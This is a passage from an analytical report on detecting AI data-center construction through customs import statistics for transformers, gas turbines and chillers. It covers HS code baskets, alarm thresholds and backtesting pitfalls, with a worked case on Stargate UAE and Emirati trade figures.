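New orders for gas turbines take the longest to fill. An executive at Mitsubishi Power put the wait at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and Wood Mackenzie puts it at six. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 in July 2026. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts of large turbines at Mitsubishi. Together with GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, these total 220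 gigawatts, which is more than three years' work for all the world's factories at Wood Mackenzie's capacity estimate of 60–70 gigawatts a year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will take about two years to build. xAI aims to bring Colossus 2 in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Neither schedule leaves time to order a power transformer after breaking ground, because the average wait in the United States is 128 weeks.

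Developers have several ways around the problem, and each distorts the import record differently. Some order equipment before they have chosen a site, so it may cross the border early and sit in a warehouse. Others pay for quicker delivery, and S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's turbine customers are willing to do this. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants. If those plants were American, the transformers never appeared in the import statistics.

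Customs analysts don't see equipment orders, so a long delivery time gives them no extra warning. The warning they get from imports depends on how long before energisation the equipment reaches the country, and good public data on that are scarce. The next table uses invented arrival windows to show how the central estimates might look month by month, in millions of dollars. Each item arrives in six equal monthly deliveries.

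| Item | Months before energisation | 200 MW, per month | 1 GW built at once, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines, if on site | 14 to 9 | 16 | 80 |
| Transformers | 12 to 7 | 8 | 38 |
| Chillers | 8 to 3 | 11 | 53 |

Transformer and chiller imports overlap for two months. During those months, a 200-megawatt grid-fed site would add $18 million a month to imports, and a one-gigawatt site would add $91 million. The low and high estimates give monthly ranges of $5–95 million for the smaller site and $25–475 million for the larger one.

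But few developers will switch on a gigawatt all at once. Suppose the large site opens in five phases of 200 megawatts, six months apart. Its busiest month would then add the same $18 million to imports as the small site's, but imports would stay at that level for more than two years. A rule based on single months couldn't distinguish the two sites. Under a rule based on 12-month totals, the phased gigawatt would register about $218 million and the small site $109 million.

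Real deliveries are also spread less evenly over time than the table shows. The three 105-MVA transformers at the smaller site's grid connection could arrive on one ship. At $90 per kilovolt-ampere, they would add $28 million to a single month's imports.

### Why a cluster may import no turbines

Developers generate their own power mainly to save time. SemiAnalysis reports that data centers in Texas request tens of gigawatts of grid power every month, but only slightly more than one gigawatt was approved in a year. It also estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt annually. At that rate, a 400-megawatt site that opens six months early gains $2–2.4 billion in revenue. Turbines for the site, with 20% spare capacity at $600 per kilowatt, would cost $288 million. Fuel and other costs reduce the gain, but a developer would still have good reason to buy turbines if any were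 available.

Where the grid can supply the site, the developer does not need its own turbines, and Epoch AI's cost model for a typical American site assumes grid power only. A utility with spare plants can serve the cluster without importing anything. Otherwise, it may order turbines for a new power station hundreds of kilometres away, which will also supply homes and factories.

The utility's turbine purchase doesn't match the cluster in size or timing. Wood Mackenzie estimates that a planned 9.2-gigawatt American gas project could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines, or roughly 310 to 380 megawatts each. One such turbine could supply more than the 200-megawatt site needs. If the utility orders one now for delivery in 2031, the cluster may have been running on existing plants for years by then. The turbine's distance from the cluster wouldn't matter by itself, because national statistics count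 it in the same total wherever it ends up.

The new power station also needs transformers to connect it to the grid. They fall under the same HS code as the cluster's transformers but arrive on the power station's construction schedule. An analyst who expects a single surge in imports could see two, years apart, or only the power station's.

Turbines therefore belong on a separate line, outside the main total. The tester can add them to the expected imports for a site known to generate its own power. A grid-fed site is expected to import none, so a month without turbine imports is not evidence that a country has no cluster.

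### Transformers, turbines and chillers as signals

The arrival times below are the invented ones from the monthly example. The delivery times are from the published sources.

| | Large transformers | Turbines | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | About one to five years | Five to six years for new orders | Five months to over a year |
| Arrival before energisation | 12 to 7 months | 14 to 9 months | 8 to 3 months |
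| Main other buyers | Utilities, wind and solar farms, heavy industry | Utilities, oil and gas companies | Hotels, hospitals, malls, factories |
| Local manufacture | In some countries | In very few countries | In many countries |
| Hidden inside modules | Rarely, because of their size | Rarely | Sometimes |

Large turbines are rare enough to count one by one. Wood Mackenzie reports that GE Vernova made about 50 large turbines a year and plans to reach 70 to 80 by late 2026. An analyst could try to trace each one to a known power station and investigate any left over. That wouldn't work as well for the smaller turbines and gas engines that some data centers use. Most turbine imports have nothing to do with computing. GE Vernova has about 100 buyers for its gas equipment, in 25 countries, and ServerNews reports that 20% of those buyers are data center operators.

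Almost every large cluster needs high-voltage transformers, whether or not it burns gas, though a site that generates all its own power may need fewer. Many other buyers need them too, which makes transformer imports a weaker sign of a cluster. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand rose by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for those that connect power plants to the grid. Data centers account for only part of this growth, because utilities are also replacing old equipment and connecting new wind and solar farms.

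Chillers arrive last, so they give the least warning. They are also harder to identify in trade data than large transformers, which have their own HS code. The international six-digit codes don't separate chillers by size, so a 3.5-megawatt machine for a data center can share a code with much smaller ones for office buildings.

Prefabrication could weaken the signal further. Linesight reports growing use of factory-built modules that combine several pieces of equipment. An importer might declare a container of transformers, switchgear and controls under a single code, perhaps the one for switchboards or for prefabricated buildings. If all the small transformers beside the halls were declared this way, the central transformer estimate for the 200-megawatt site would fall by half, to about $23 million. The large transformers at the grid connection would still appear under their own code, because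 at 200 tonnes they are too big for a standard container.

Backup generators may be worth adding to these three. Operators often install enough of them to run the whole data center, according to Epoch AI, and few other buyers need that many in one place. Linesight reports a wait of 100 to 105 weeks for large units in the Americas. But Epoch AI also finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand, so the signal may be weakest for the largest sites, which matter most.

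Large transformers are probably the best single item to track, with chillers as a check, because a new substation also needs transformers but hardly any cooling. Chillers are less useful on their own because new hotels need them too, though not 100-MVA transformers. A rise in transformer imports followed a few months later by a rise in chiller imports is therefore better evidence of a data center than either rise alone, but building a substation and a hotel district at the same time would produce the same pattern.

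## Building the import series and the alarm rule

Once a tester knows roughly what a cluster imports, they have to choose the HS codes, choose whose published trade statistics to use, measure what the country normally imports, and set an alarm threshold above that level. They also have to record the date each figure came out, because nobody could have used it earlier.

### Choosing the codes

The Harmonized System has no code for data center equipment, so the basket has to consist of codes that other buyers use too. The table lists the main candidates. Most of the definitions come from two national tariffs: USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States Revision 2* (2026) for electrical equipment, and the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2026) for turbines. (USITC is the U.S. International Trade Commission.)

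| Equipment | HS code | Scope | Other goods or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers at the grid connection | 8504.23 | Liquid-insulated, over 10,000 kVA | Substations, power stations, smelters |
| Transformers beside the halls | 8504.22 | Liquid-insulated, 650 to 10,000 kVA | Factories, wind and solar farms |
| The same, dry type | 8504.34 | Not liquid-insulated, over 500 kVA | Large buildings |
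| Gas turbines | 8411.82 | Over 5,000 kW | Some aircraft turbines, pipeline compressors |
| Turbines with generators | 8502.39 | Generating sets without piston engines, except wind | Steam-turbine sets |
| Diesel backup generators | 8502.13 | Over 375 kVA | Hospitals, mines |
| Gas-engine generators | 8502.20 | Spark-ignition, any size | Portable generators for homes |
| Water chillers | 8418.69 | Various refrigerating equipment | Ice machines, industrial freezers |
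| Packaged air conditioners | 8415.82 | With a fan and a refrigerating unit | Offices, shops |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 8535.21, 8535.29 | Below 72.5 kV; 72.5 kV and above | Utilities |
| Assembled switchgear | 8537.20 | Panels for more than 1,000 volts | Utilities, factories |

The core basket should be the three transformer codes plus 8418.69, because the import estimates cover chillers and transformers at both voltage stages. Tracking 8504.23 alone would exclude imports by many other buyers, but it would also count only half the expected value of a cluster's transformers. Turbines should have their own series, since a grid-fed site imports none. Switchgear and backup generators are also better tracked separately, as supporting evidence.

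One turbine can appear under several codes. A turbine shipped alone belongs in 8411.82, but one that arrives with its generator as a complete set falls under chapter 85 of the tariff, according to Wove's *Siemens SGT6-8000H Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine*, a page on a commercial classification site. The likely code there is 8502.39. A generator shipped separately goes under 8501.64, and loose casings and rotors count as parts under 8411.99. A tester who tracked only 8411.82 could miss a whole power plant, or mistake a change in how one manufacturer ships its turbines for a fall in demand. The turbine series should sum 8411.82, 8502.39 and 8501.64, and leave out parts because existing turbines need spares every year.

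Chillers are also hard to classify. Machines that chill water usually go under 8418.69, while 8415.82 covers air conditioners "incorporating a refrigerating unit", in the standard wording reproduced on the Government of Vanuatu's page *Other incorporating a refrigerating unit*. Customs offices may not agree on where a large rooftop unit belongs. The World Customs Organization (WCO) explains in *Harmonized System* that the final classification depends on the importing country's own tariff. If a hot country appears to import hardly any chillers under 8418.69, the tester should check the other code before concluding that the country makes its own.

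The six-digit import total for 8504.23 includes transformers that the longer codes in national tariffs separate by size. The American tariff divides 8504.23 into three size bands, the highest of which starts above 100 MVA. The three 105-MVA transformers in the 200-megawatt example would fall in that band, among far fewer other machines. But a developer could connect the same site with four 70-MVA transformers, any three of which could carry the load. These would fall in the middle band, so a series built only on the highest band would miss them.

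The longer codes also change more often. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) gives the example of Brussels sprouts, whose single American code became two, organic and other, on 1 July 2026. If a transformer code were split in the same way, a series that followed the old number would drop to zero on the day of the change. USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS) Archive* has editions back to 1989, so a tester can check which codes existed on any date since then.

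The six-digit codes change only with a new edition of the Harmonized System. The current edition took effect in January 2022, and the next is due in 2028. A test on 2022 to 2027 therefore stays within one edition, but a baseline that reaches further back may include codes from an earlier one. The WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* link the current edition to the previous one, but they are a guide without legal force, and officials disagreed about some of the links.

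The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) has a ready-made list of about a hundred "AI-enabling" products, but it is the wrong list for finding a data center. Most entries, such as pure silicon, polishing brushes and a women's clothing code that includes cleanroom suits, are for making chips, so the list might help someone find a chip factory. It omits large transformers, gas turbines, chillers, generating sets and high-voltage switchgear. The only power transformers it includes are rated at 1 to 16 kVA, thousands of times smaller than those at a cluster's grid connection.

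### Choosing the records

The importing country's own monthly figures are usually the best place to start, because they cover every supplier. If those figures are late, incomplete or suspect, mirror data can replace them.

Mirror data need some care because exporters publish on different dates. Suppose five countries sell transformers to a Gulf state, and by mid-May only three of them have released their March figures. The March total will look low, then rise as the other two publish, even if nothing unusual happened that month. The tester should compare the three countries' sales with sales from the same three in earlier years. A series also shouldn't switch from national to mirror data partway through. The two treat freight costs and re-exports differently, so the switch can produce a jump that looks like a cluster.

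Shipment records are too patchy to provide a baseline in most countries, but they are useful after an alarm for identifying who bought the equipment. Some governments publish partial substitutes. For example, HMRC, Britain's tax and customs authority, has a page for large transformers, *Liquid dielectric transformers, having a power handling capacity > 10.000 kVA*, with a search for businesses that traded in them with countries outside the EU.

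The tester should save weights and unit counts along with values. The American tariff requires both for most transformers, but only a count for generating sets and circuit breakers. It defines weight as the full weight on the transformer's nameplate, including oil and cooling equipment but excluding pallets. Other countries may record the shipped weight, and large transformers often travel without their oil, so weights are safer to compare within a country than between countries.

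### Setting the baseline

The baseline is an estimate of what the country would have imported without a new cluster. The simplest version is the average of past periods, together with their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical period is from the average. A five-year window would usually be long enough to include a few ordinary power projects. The window should end at least a year before the period being tested, and two years would be safer for a campus built in phases. Otherwise, early deliveries to the cluster raise both the average and the standard deviation, which makes the cluster harder to detect.

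If imports were already growing, a flat average is too low as a baseline, and growth alone will set off the alarm. The tester can instead extend the past trend and measure deviations from it. Monthly series may also need a seasonal correction, for example if chillers tend to arrive before summer.

Deciding whether to keep past spikes in the baseline is harder. Suppose the country imported $150 million of transformers for a power station four years ago. Dropping that year makes the standard deviation smaller and the rule more sensitive, but then the next power station will set off the alarm. The tester should keep the spike unless they are willing to check every period against a public list of power projects and remove those projects' expected imports.

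### Two alarm rules

A standard-score rule judges each period separately:

*standard score = (imports − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation*

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, such as 2. If ordinary variation followed a bell curve, 2.3% of periods would pass that threshold by chance. That means one false alarm in 44 years with annual data, but one in less than four years with monthly data, which has twelve times as many chances. Raising the monthly threshold to 2.75 reduces the rate to about one in 28 years.

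A cumulative-sum rule adds up small excesses over time:

*new sum = previous sum + standard score − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)*

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set limit. The allowance lowers the sum in ordinary months, so random ups and downs don't accumulate. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, this rule would also give about one false alarm in 28 years of monthly data, so it can be compared fairly with a standard-score threshold of 2.75.

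In a hypothetical country where each series has a standard deviation of $20 million a month, importing a single 150-megawatt gas turbine at $400 per kilowatt adds $60 million to one month's imports. That gives a standard score of 3, so the standard-score rule raises an alarm that month. The cumulative sum rises to 2.5, then falls to zero over the next five months without raising an alarm.

For a slow rise, however, the cumulative sum is faster. The gigawatt campus built in five phases would add about $18 million in each month of steady deliveries, or 0.9 standard deviations. That is below the 2.75 needed for an alarm, so the standard-score rule would trigger only in a month when other imports also happened to be high. This would take about 31 months on average, and the deliveries might be over by then. The cumulative sum would grow by 0.4 a month and reach its limit in about ten months.

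The standard-score rule therefore suits turbines, and the cumulative sum suits the core basket in a country where developers build in phases. Neither would catch everything. If the three grid transformers for a 200-megawatt site arrived together, they would add $28 million, a score of only 1.4. Running both rules on every series would catch a little more but cause more false alarms, so the tester should assign one rule to each series before starting.

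The false-alarm rates above are too low for real trade in heavy equipment, which doesn't follow a bell curve. Many months have few deliveries, and an occasional month has a great many. It is safer to run the rule on past years and on similar countries without large clusters, and raise the threshold until false alarms are acceptably rare.

### Removing worldwide price increases

When prices climb as steeply as those of gas turbines, import values rise without any increase in the number of machines. Similar countries face much the same prices, so their imports can serve as a correction:

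*adjusted imports = imports ÷ median growth factor of the comparison countries*

Suppose a country's imports of the core basket rise from $200 million to $320 million, while the median comparison country's rise by 50%. Dividing $320 million by 1.5 gives $213 million at the old prices, so only $13 million of the $120 million rise is left to explain. The median works better than the average here because a single country with a new smelter can't move the median far.

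The correction assumes that prices are the only thing the countries have in common. If the comparison countries are also building data centers, the correction removes part of the signal along with the price increase, so they should be countries where a search found no large cluster. Many of them will also be the test's negative controls, and each control has to be left out of the group used to correct its own imports. Otherwise it would partly be compared with itself, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

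Contracts add some error because a country that ordered early may be paying an older price than its neighbours. The expected value of a cluster's imports also has to use the same prices as the series. After a 50% price increase, equipment worth $0.15 million per megawatt at today's prices is worth $0.10 million per megawatt in a series that uses the old prices.

### Keeping later knowledge out of the test

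Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that nobody had at the time. It makes a rule look better than it would have been in practice, and even a careful tester can introduce it by accident.

Revised data are one reason a test can overstate how early the alarm would have come. Statistics offices correct their figures as late declarations arrive and errors come to light. Suppose the alarm threshold is $100 million, and a country first publishes its December imports in February as $90 million, then raises the figure to $130 million in August. An analyst at the time would have had no alarm until August. A tester who downloads the series today sees only the $130 million and dates the alarm to February, six months too early.

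The test should use data vintages, which are the figures as they stood on each date. The tester should log every published version of a figure in a separate row, with its date, and apply the alarm rule only to the rows that existed on the day in question. This applies to the baseline as well as the latest month. Where a statistics office overwrites its old figures, archived web pages and press releases may preserve some of them. If no earlier version survives, the tester can date the alarm to the latest known revision, which may understate the warning time but can't overstate it. Anyone planning a future test should start saving monthly copies now.

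If the basket is chosen after seeing which goods surged, it will appear to detect the cluster even if those surges were chance. The Harmonized System has more than 5,000 six-digit codes, and more than a hundred of them would pass a threshold of two standard deviations in any given year even if nothing unusual were happening. Someone who searches for codes that rose before a cluster opened will therefore find plenty to put in the basket.

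The tester should instead choose the codes from engineering needs, record them with a date, and not change them afterwards. A list made by someone else can bring in later knowledge. The WTO's data page, *AI-Enabling Products* (2025), gives 2025 as its year of first publication, so a rule that used that list couldn't have run in 2024. Software can also bring in later knowledge. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the import codes, and such a model may have learned from news reports which goods were booming. That matters little for describing trade, which was Waugh's aim, but it would spoil a backtest.

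Anyone choosing a basket in late 2026 already knows that transformers are scarce, so hindsight could influence the choice. The engineering case for including transformers is much older than the shortage, which reduces this concern. The cleanest test would be to publish a basket and a rule now and see whether they pick up the equipment that has yet to arrive for Stargate UAE's unfinished later phases.

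Tuning the threshold on the clusters used to test it is probably the easiest mistake to make. If the rule flags the UAE at 1.7 standard deviations but not at 2, the tester will be inclined to report 1.7. To avoid this, the tester sets the threshold using Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the United States, applies it unchanged to the UAE, and then repeats the process, leaving out each of the other countries in turn. Only the results for the left-out countries count. The threshold has to be in standard deviations because a dollar figure that suits Malaysia would be useless in the United States.

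With four countries, leaving out one at a time gives only four results, and they aren't fully independent because all four countries were buying during the same worldwide boom. A threshold that works in three of them in 2025 partly reflects conditions that year. Testing it on earlier years, and on controls that weren't used to set it, would help. The tester should also report every version of the rule they tried, because they are likely to change the allowance and rerun everything after a disappointing result, and the left-out country is then no longer unseen.

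### The smallest cluster the rule can catch

The minimum detectable build is the smallest cluster, in megawatts of facility power, whose imports would trigger the alarm in a given country:

*minimum detectable build = alarm threshold in dollars ÷ import value per megawatt*

The threshold in dollars is the number of standard deviations that sets off the alarm, multiplied by the dollar value of one standard deviation. In an invented example, a country's core basket has a standard deviation of $80 million a year, the alarm goes off at two standard deviations, and a cluster imports $0.15 million of equipment per megawatt. The threshold is then $160 million, and the minimum detectable build is about 1,070 megawatts. A 200-megawatt site adds only $30 million, which raises the chance of an alarm that year from 2.3% to about 5%.

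Even a 1,070-megawatt cluster would be detected only about half the time. It would bring imports exactly to the threshold in a year when other imports were average, and other imports are below average in half of all years. A cluster would have to be about 1,750 megawatts to have a 90% chance of detection.

The table shows how the answer changes with the data and the basket. All the standard deviations are invented. The alarm rule uses a threshold of two standard deviations in every row.

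| Version | Standard deviation | Imports per megawatt in the period | Minimum detectable build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, core basket | $80 million | $0.15 million | 1,070 MW |
| Same, central import estimate | $80 million | $0.54 million | 300 MW |
| Quarterly, everything arrives in one quarter | $40 million | $0.15 million | 530 MW |
| Quarterly, arrivals spread over a year | $40 million | $0.0375 million | 2,130 MW |
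| Annual, transformer weight | 1,500 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 600 MW |
| Annual, transformers only | $60 million | $0.07 million | 1,710 MW |
| Annual, chillers only | $53 million | $0.08 million | 1,330 MW |
| Annual, core basket plus turbines, grid-fed site | $170 million | $0.15 million | 2,270 MW |

The minimum detectable build depends most on the import value per megawatt. The example uses $0.15 million, the earlier low estimate for a grid-fed site. Using the central estimate of $0.54 million lowers the minimum detectable build to about 300 megawatts under the same rule. A manufacturer's price list could therefore improve the test more than a better formula would.

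Quarterly data can make a cluster easier or harder to detect, depending on how its equipment arrives. If quarters vary independently, the standard deviation for a quarter is half that for a year, so a cluster whose equipment all arrives in one quarter needs to be only half as large to trigger the alarm. If the same equipment arrives evenly over four quarters, each quarter contains only a fourth of it, and the minimum detectable build doubles. Quarterly testing also gives four chances a year for a false alarm instead of one. Keeping the yearly false alarm rate the same would require a threshold of about 2.5 standard deviations, which raises the 530 megawatts to about 670. However, quarterly figures can be read sooner.

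Unlike value, weight doesn't rise with prices. Studies of the wider boom have the same problem with prices, and Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) points out that Waugh's figures on AI-related trade don't separate price from volume. In the table, weight lowers the minimum detectable build to 600 megawatts, but only because the invented standard deviation is small compared with what a cluster adds. A country rebuilding its grid could have steady prices and widely varying tonnages. American data also give no weights for generating sets or breakers, so weight works for only part of the basket there. For large turbines, a count of machines is better than either weight or value.

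Combining codes helps when each one adds more signal than noise. In the invented country, the smallest detectable cluster is 1,710 megawatts using transformers alone, 1,330 using chillers alone, and 1,070 using both. The limit falls because a cluster raises both series, while their random variations partly cancel out. If a building boom always raised the two at the same time, nothing would cancel, and the combined limit would be about 1,510 megawatts, worse than chillers alone. Adding turbines would raise the limit even more for a grid-fed cluster, because it adds no turbine imports and the turbines' invented standard deviation of $150 million more than doubles the noise.

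The standard deviation depends heavily on the size of the economy. In the first row of the table, a small country with a standard deviation a tenth as large, $8 million a year, would have a minimum detectable build of 107 megawatts. For a large importer with a standard deviation ten times as large, the minimum would be more than 10 gigawatts.

The schedule can also matter more than the final size. A gigawatt campus that adds 200 megawatts every six months imports equipment for only 400 megawatts a year. At $0.15 million per megawatt, that is $60 million a year, which is less than one standard deviation. The annual rule would probably miss the campus in every year of construction. At $0.54 million per megawatt, the total is $216 million a year, well above the $160 million threshold.

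## The test on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both import heavy electrical equipment, and both began building large AI clusters in 2025. The test can't be completed for either country yet. The UAE's detailed import figures end before Stargate's equipment arrived, and nobody has confirmed that the main new sites in either country are running. The published figures do allow a partial test, because how much each country's imports varied before the clusters determines how large a cluster would have to be to stand out.

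### When an analyst could have read the Stargate UAE signal

The announcement date below comes from MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025), the equipment statement from The National, and the construction dates and forecasts from Epoch AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | The two governments announce the 5 GW campus |
| 9 June 2025 | Land clearing begins |
| 16 October 2025 | G42 says it has bought all equipment with long delivery times and received the first mechanical systems |
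| 16 November 2025 | Latest satellite image: two buildings partly built |
| 1 December 2026 | Forecast start of the first 200 MW, unconfirmed |
| January 2028 | Median forecast for the full gigawatt |

The first 200 megawatts had apparently not started operating by late November 2026. Epoch AI still listed no running capacity on 23 November, though it had no newer image, and Data Center Map's directory entry *Stargate UAE* lists the site as under construction.

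If G42, the Emirati AI company behind the campus, had ordered a large transformer on the day of its October 2025 statement, the average American wait of 128 weeks would have put delivery at the end of March 2028, more than a year after the first phase was due. Khazna, G42's data center company, must have ordered earlier, paid for faster delivery or found transformers elsewhere. Its chief executive spoke the same day of what the team had achieved "in just 12 months", which puts the start around October 2024, seven months before the campus was announced. Khazna may have placed some orders in those months, but customs records only show arrivals, and there was no cleared land to deliver to until June 2025.

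The UAE's own figures would have come too late to help. In June 2026, the World Bank's *United Arab Emirates Trade at a Glance* still stopped at 2023, so the 2024 figures were missing at least 17 months after the year ended. Other official series are more recent but too coarse to separate transformers from other electrical goods. CEIC's *United Arab Emirates Re-Exports* had broad product groups up to June 2024, and CEIC's *United Arab Emirates Trade Balance* had monthly totals for all goods up to March 2025.

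Exporters usually publish their records sooner. The next table assumes that they publish after three months, and that the UAE takes as long to publish its product figures for 2025 as it had already taken with those for 2024. Warning times are in months.

| Signal | First readable | Against the announcement | Against the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's statement | 16 October 2025 | −5 | 13 |
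| Exporters' records of the October deliveries | End of January 2026 | −8 | 10 |
| UAE product figures for 2025 | June 2027 at the earliest | −25 | −6 |

Only the exporters' records give useful warning, and only of energisation. Ten months is a generous estimate of that warning, because it counts from the first deliveries, which were probably too small to trigger an alarm. If most of the equipment left the exporting countries in March 2026, the warning would shrink to five months. By March 2026 the public also had better evidence of the site's purpose, from a report in The National that in November 2025 the United States had authorised the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42.

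The Emirati government can see much more than outsiders. According to the International Energy Agency's *List of goods subject to import and export restrictions* (2024), importers need official approval to bring in cooling machines or any transformer above 500 kVA. Those applications would give excellent early warning to an inspector whom the government was willing to help, but they would be no use if the government itself were hiding the site.

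### Al Dhafra and Fujairah F3: the same signal with different meanings

Abu Dhabi National Energy Company (Taqa) is building a one-gigawatt gas plant in Abu Dhabi's Al Dhafra region that industry sources have linked to AI. In an article written after 11 March 2025, MEED reported that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia would supply the turbines. It also said that industry sources had told it the year before that the plant would support the national AI strategy. If MEED published the sources' claim when it heard it, readers had a clue at least four months before the campus announcement.

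Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project* describes an order for four turbines and their generators. It dates the plant's power purchase agreement to April 2025 and the start of operation to May 2027. At the central price of $400 per kilowatt, the turbines would add about $400 million to imports. No arrival date is public. If the turbines arrive in the invented window used earlier, 14 to 9 months before operation, they would land between March and August 2026 and appear in exporters' records between June and November.

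The customs signal gives 6 to 11 months' warning of the power plant and zero to six months' warning of the first 200 megawatts, but it comes 13 to 18 months after the campus announcement. Contract news therefore came more than a year before the customs data, and it also included the reason somebody wanted the power, which a customs table can't contain. Even with that information, the plant is a poor guide to the campus's timing, because the first phase of the campus should be running five months before the plant is.

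Turbines that arrived in February 2023 show what happens without the contract news. AD Ports Group's *Fujairah Terminals Handles Three Gas Turbines for Fujairah F3 Power Plant Project* (2023) describes three machines of 528 tonnes each, for a 2,400-megawatt public power station on the east coast. The station burns gas and uses the waste heat to make steam. If the gas turbines supply the typical two-thirds of the output, their capacity is 1.6 gigawatts, which would cost $320 million at the older price of $200 per kilowatt.

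The two orders are so similar in value that a threshold low enough to flag Al Dhafra would very likely have flagged Fujairah F3 too, two years before anyone announced Stargate UAE. An analyst could easily have dismissed Fujairah F3, since the port named the power station, its owners and its builder. But the same check would also rule out Al Dhafra, whose turbines are going to a named public power station with a state buyer for the electricity. Tracing turbines to known power stations therefore works for clusters with their own private plants but not for those that run on the grid.

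A tester also needs the right trade code, because heading 8411, the four-digit group that includes power turbines, also covers jet engines, and the UAE is a centre for airlines and aircraft repair. OEC, a trade data site, labels the whole heading "Gas Turbines" and gives Emirati imports of $5.05 billion in 2022. Al Dhafra's four machines would be 8% of that. Imports from the United States alone grew by $1.42 billion between 2021 and 2022, three and a half times the value of those machines. American records would have misled a tester in the same way, since OEC lists "gas turbines" as the second-largest American export to the UAE in 2022, at $1.86 billion. The shipment records in TradeInt's *Uae Import Data for Gas Turbines Under HS Code 8411* (2026) list a Kazakh airline, an aircraft repair plant and one firm that services industrial turbines.

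Weight would separate the two kinds of machine well. The three Fujairah turbines weighed 1,584 tonnes, whereas the largest airliner engine weighs less than ten. For Al Dhafra, the best series would be Italian exports to the UAE under 8411.82 and 8502.39, by weight and month. This series would take little work to assemble and is the most useful data the turbine test lacks.

### A power station that left no mark on transformer imports

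TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024) gives the UAE's transformer trade for 2023. The figures for earlier years come from unsigned statistics pages. *United Arab Emirates* covers large transformers from 2015 to 2019, and companion pages cover medium-sized and dry-type ones. The table is in millions of dollars.

| HS code | Imports, 2018 | Imports, 2019 | Imports, 2023 | Exports, 2023 |
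|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8504.23, large transformers | 110 | 123 | 158 | 53 |
| 8504.22, medium transformers | Missing | 51 | 16.5 | 39 |
| 8504.34, dry-type transformers | 71 | 69 | 38 | 7 |
| 8418.69, chillers | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Imports of large transformers averaged $145 million a year from 2015 to 2019, with a standard deviation of $27 million. The 2023 figure was only half a standard deviation above that average, although Khazna had expanded greatly by then.

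The first two Stargate buildings should use 200 megawatts of IT power, or 280 megawatts of facility power at an overhead of 1.4. On the earlier central assumptions, they would import $32 million of large transformers, with a range of $10–222 million. It would take $54 million to trigger an alarm set at two standard deviations. The alarm would therefore probably miss the first phase, even if everything arrived in one year and Khazna's Ajman site imported nothing.

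The minimum detectable build is about 470 megawatts of facility power. With only five years of data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from $16 million to $77 million, which would put the minimum between 280 and 1,350 megawatts. The full gigawatt, at 1,400 megawatts of facility power, should be detectable at almost any minimum in that range if its equipment arrived within a year.

Fujairah F3, a 2,400-megawatt power station, gives a reason to doubt that. A station that size needs about 2,530 MVA of transformers to feed the grid, slightly more than the 2,210 MVA the full Stargate gigawatt would need at its own grid connection, so it is a fair comparison. At $90 per kVA with 80% imported, its transformers should have added $182 million to imports. The owners planned to start the station up in 2023, so most of those imports should have arrived in 2022 or 2023.

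The records show little or no increase in the UAE's imports of these transformers. It imported $158 million worth in 2023. For 2022, OEC lists the five largest importers, and the UAE isn't among them, so it bought no more than the fifth, which imported $147 million worth. The two years total at most $305 million, compared with $289 million for two average years in the baseline. A power station the size of the finished cluster may have raised imports by up to $16 million, or not at all.

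Several explanations are possible. The transformers may have come in 2021 or cost much less than $90 per kVA, other buyers may have cut back, or the figures from different compilers may not match. The importer may also have declared the equipment under another code. Wroclaw University of Economics and Business' *Extreme Import Bottlenecks* lists $78.7 billion of Emirati imports in 2023 as "commodities not specified according to kind". That is a sixth of the country's imports and 500 times its recorded purchases of large transformers. Outsiders can't tell whether any of it is electrical equipment. Any of these explanations could also apply to a data center.

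Re-exports make the large-transformer figures harder to interpret. In 2019, the UAE re-exported $4.7 million of large transformers, about 4% of what it imported. By 2023, its exports under the same code had reached $53 million, but that figure includes any transformers made in Emirati factories. The value of imported transformers that stayed in the country therefore lies somewhere between total imports and imports minus $53 million, a range about as wide as the alarm threshold.

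The smaller transformers beside the halls are a worse signal. The UAE's exports of medium transformers in 2023 were worth more than twice its imports, so it almost certainly makes them. It was also the world's largest re-exporter of that size in 2019, but those re-exports were worth $16 million, too little to explain the 2023 exports. Dubai Municipality's *Electrical Vendors New* (2026) lists approved makers in Jebel Ali and Abu Dhabi whose transformers reduce 11,000 volts to 400, as the halls require. G42 also said in October 2025 that modular components for Stargate had entered production, and some of the small transformers may be inside them. Imports under the two smaller codes fell from $121 million in 2019 to $55 million in 2023, a change twice as large as the $32 million expected from the first two buildings.

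Heading 8504 as a whole is too broad to fill these gaps. Static converters make up 70% of it, and their code covers phone chargers and solar inverters as well as the battery-backed power supplies in data centers. The $282 million (27%) rise in imports under the heading in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a building boom.

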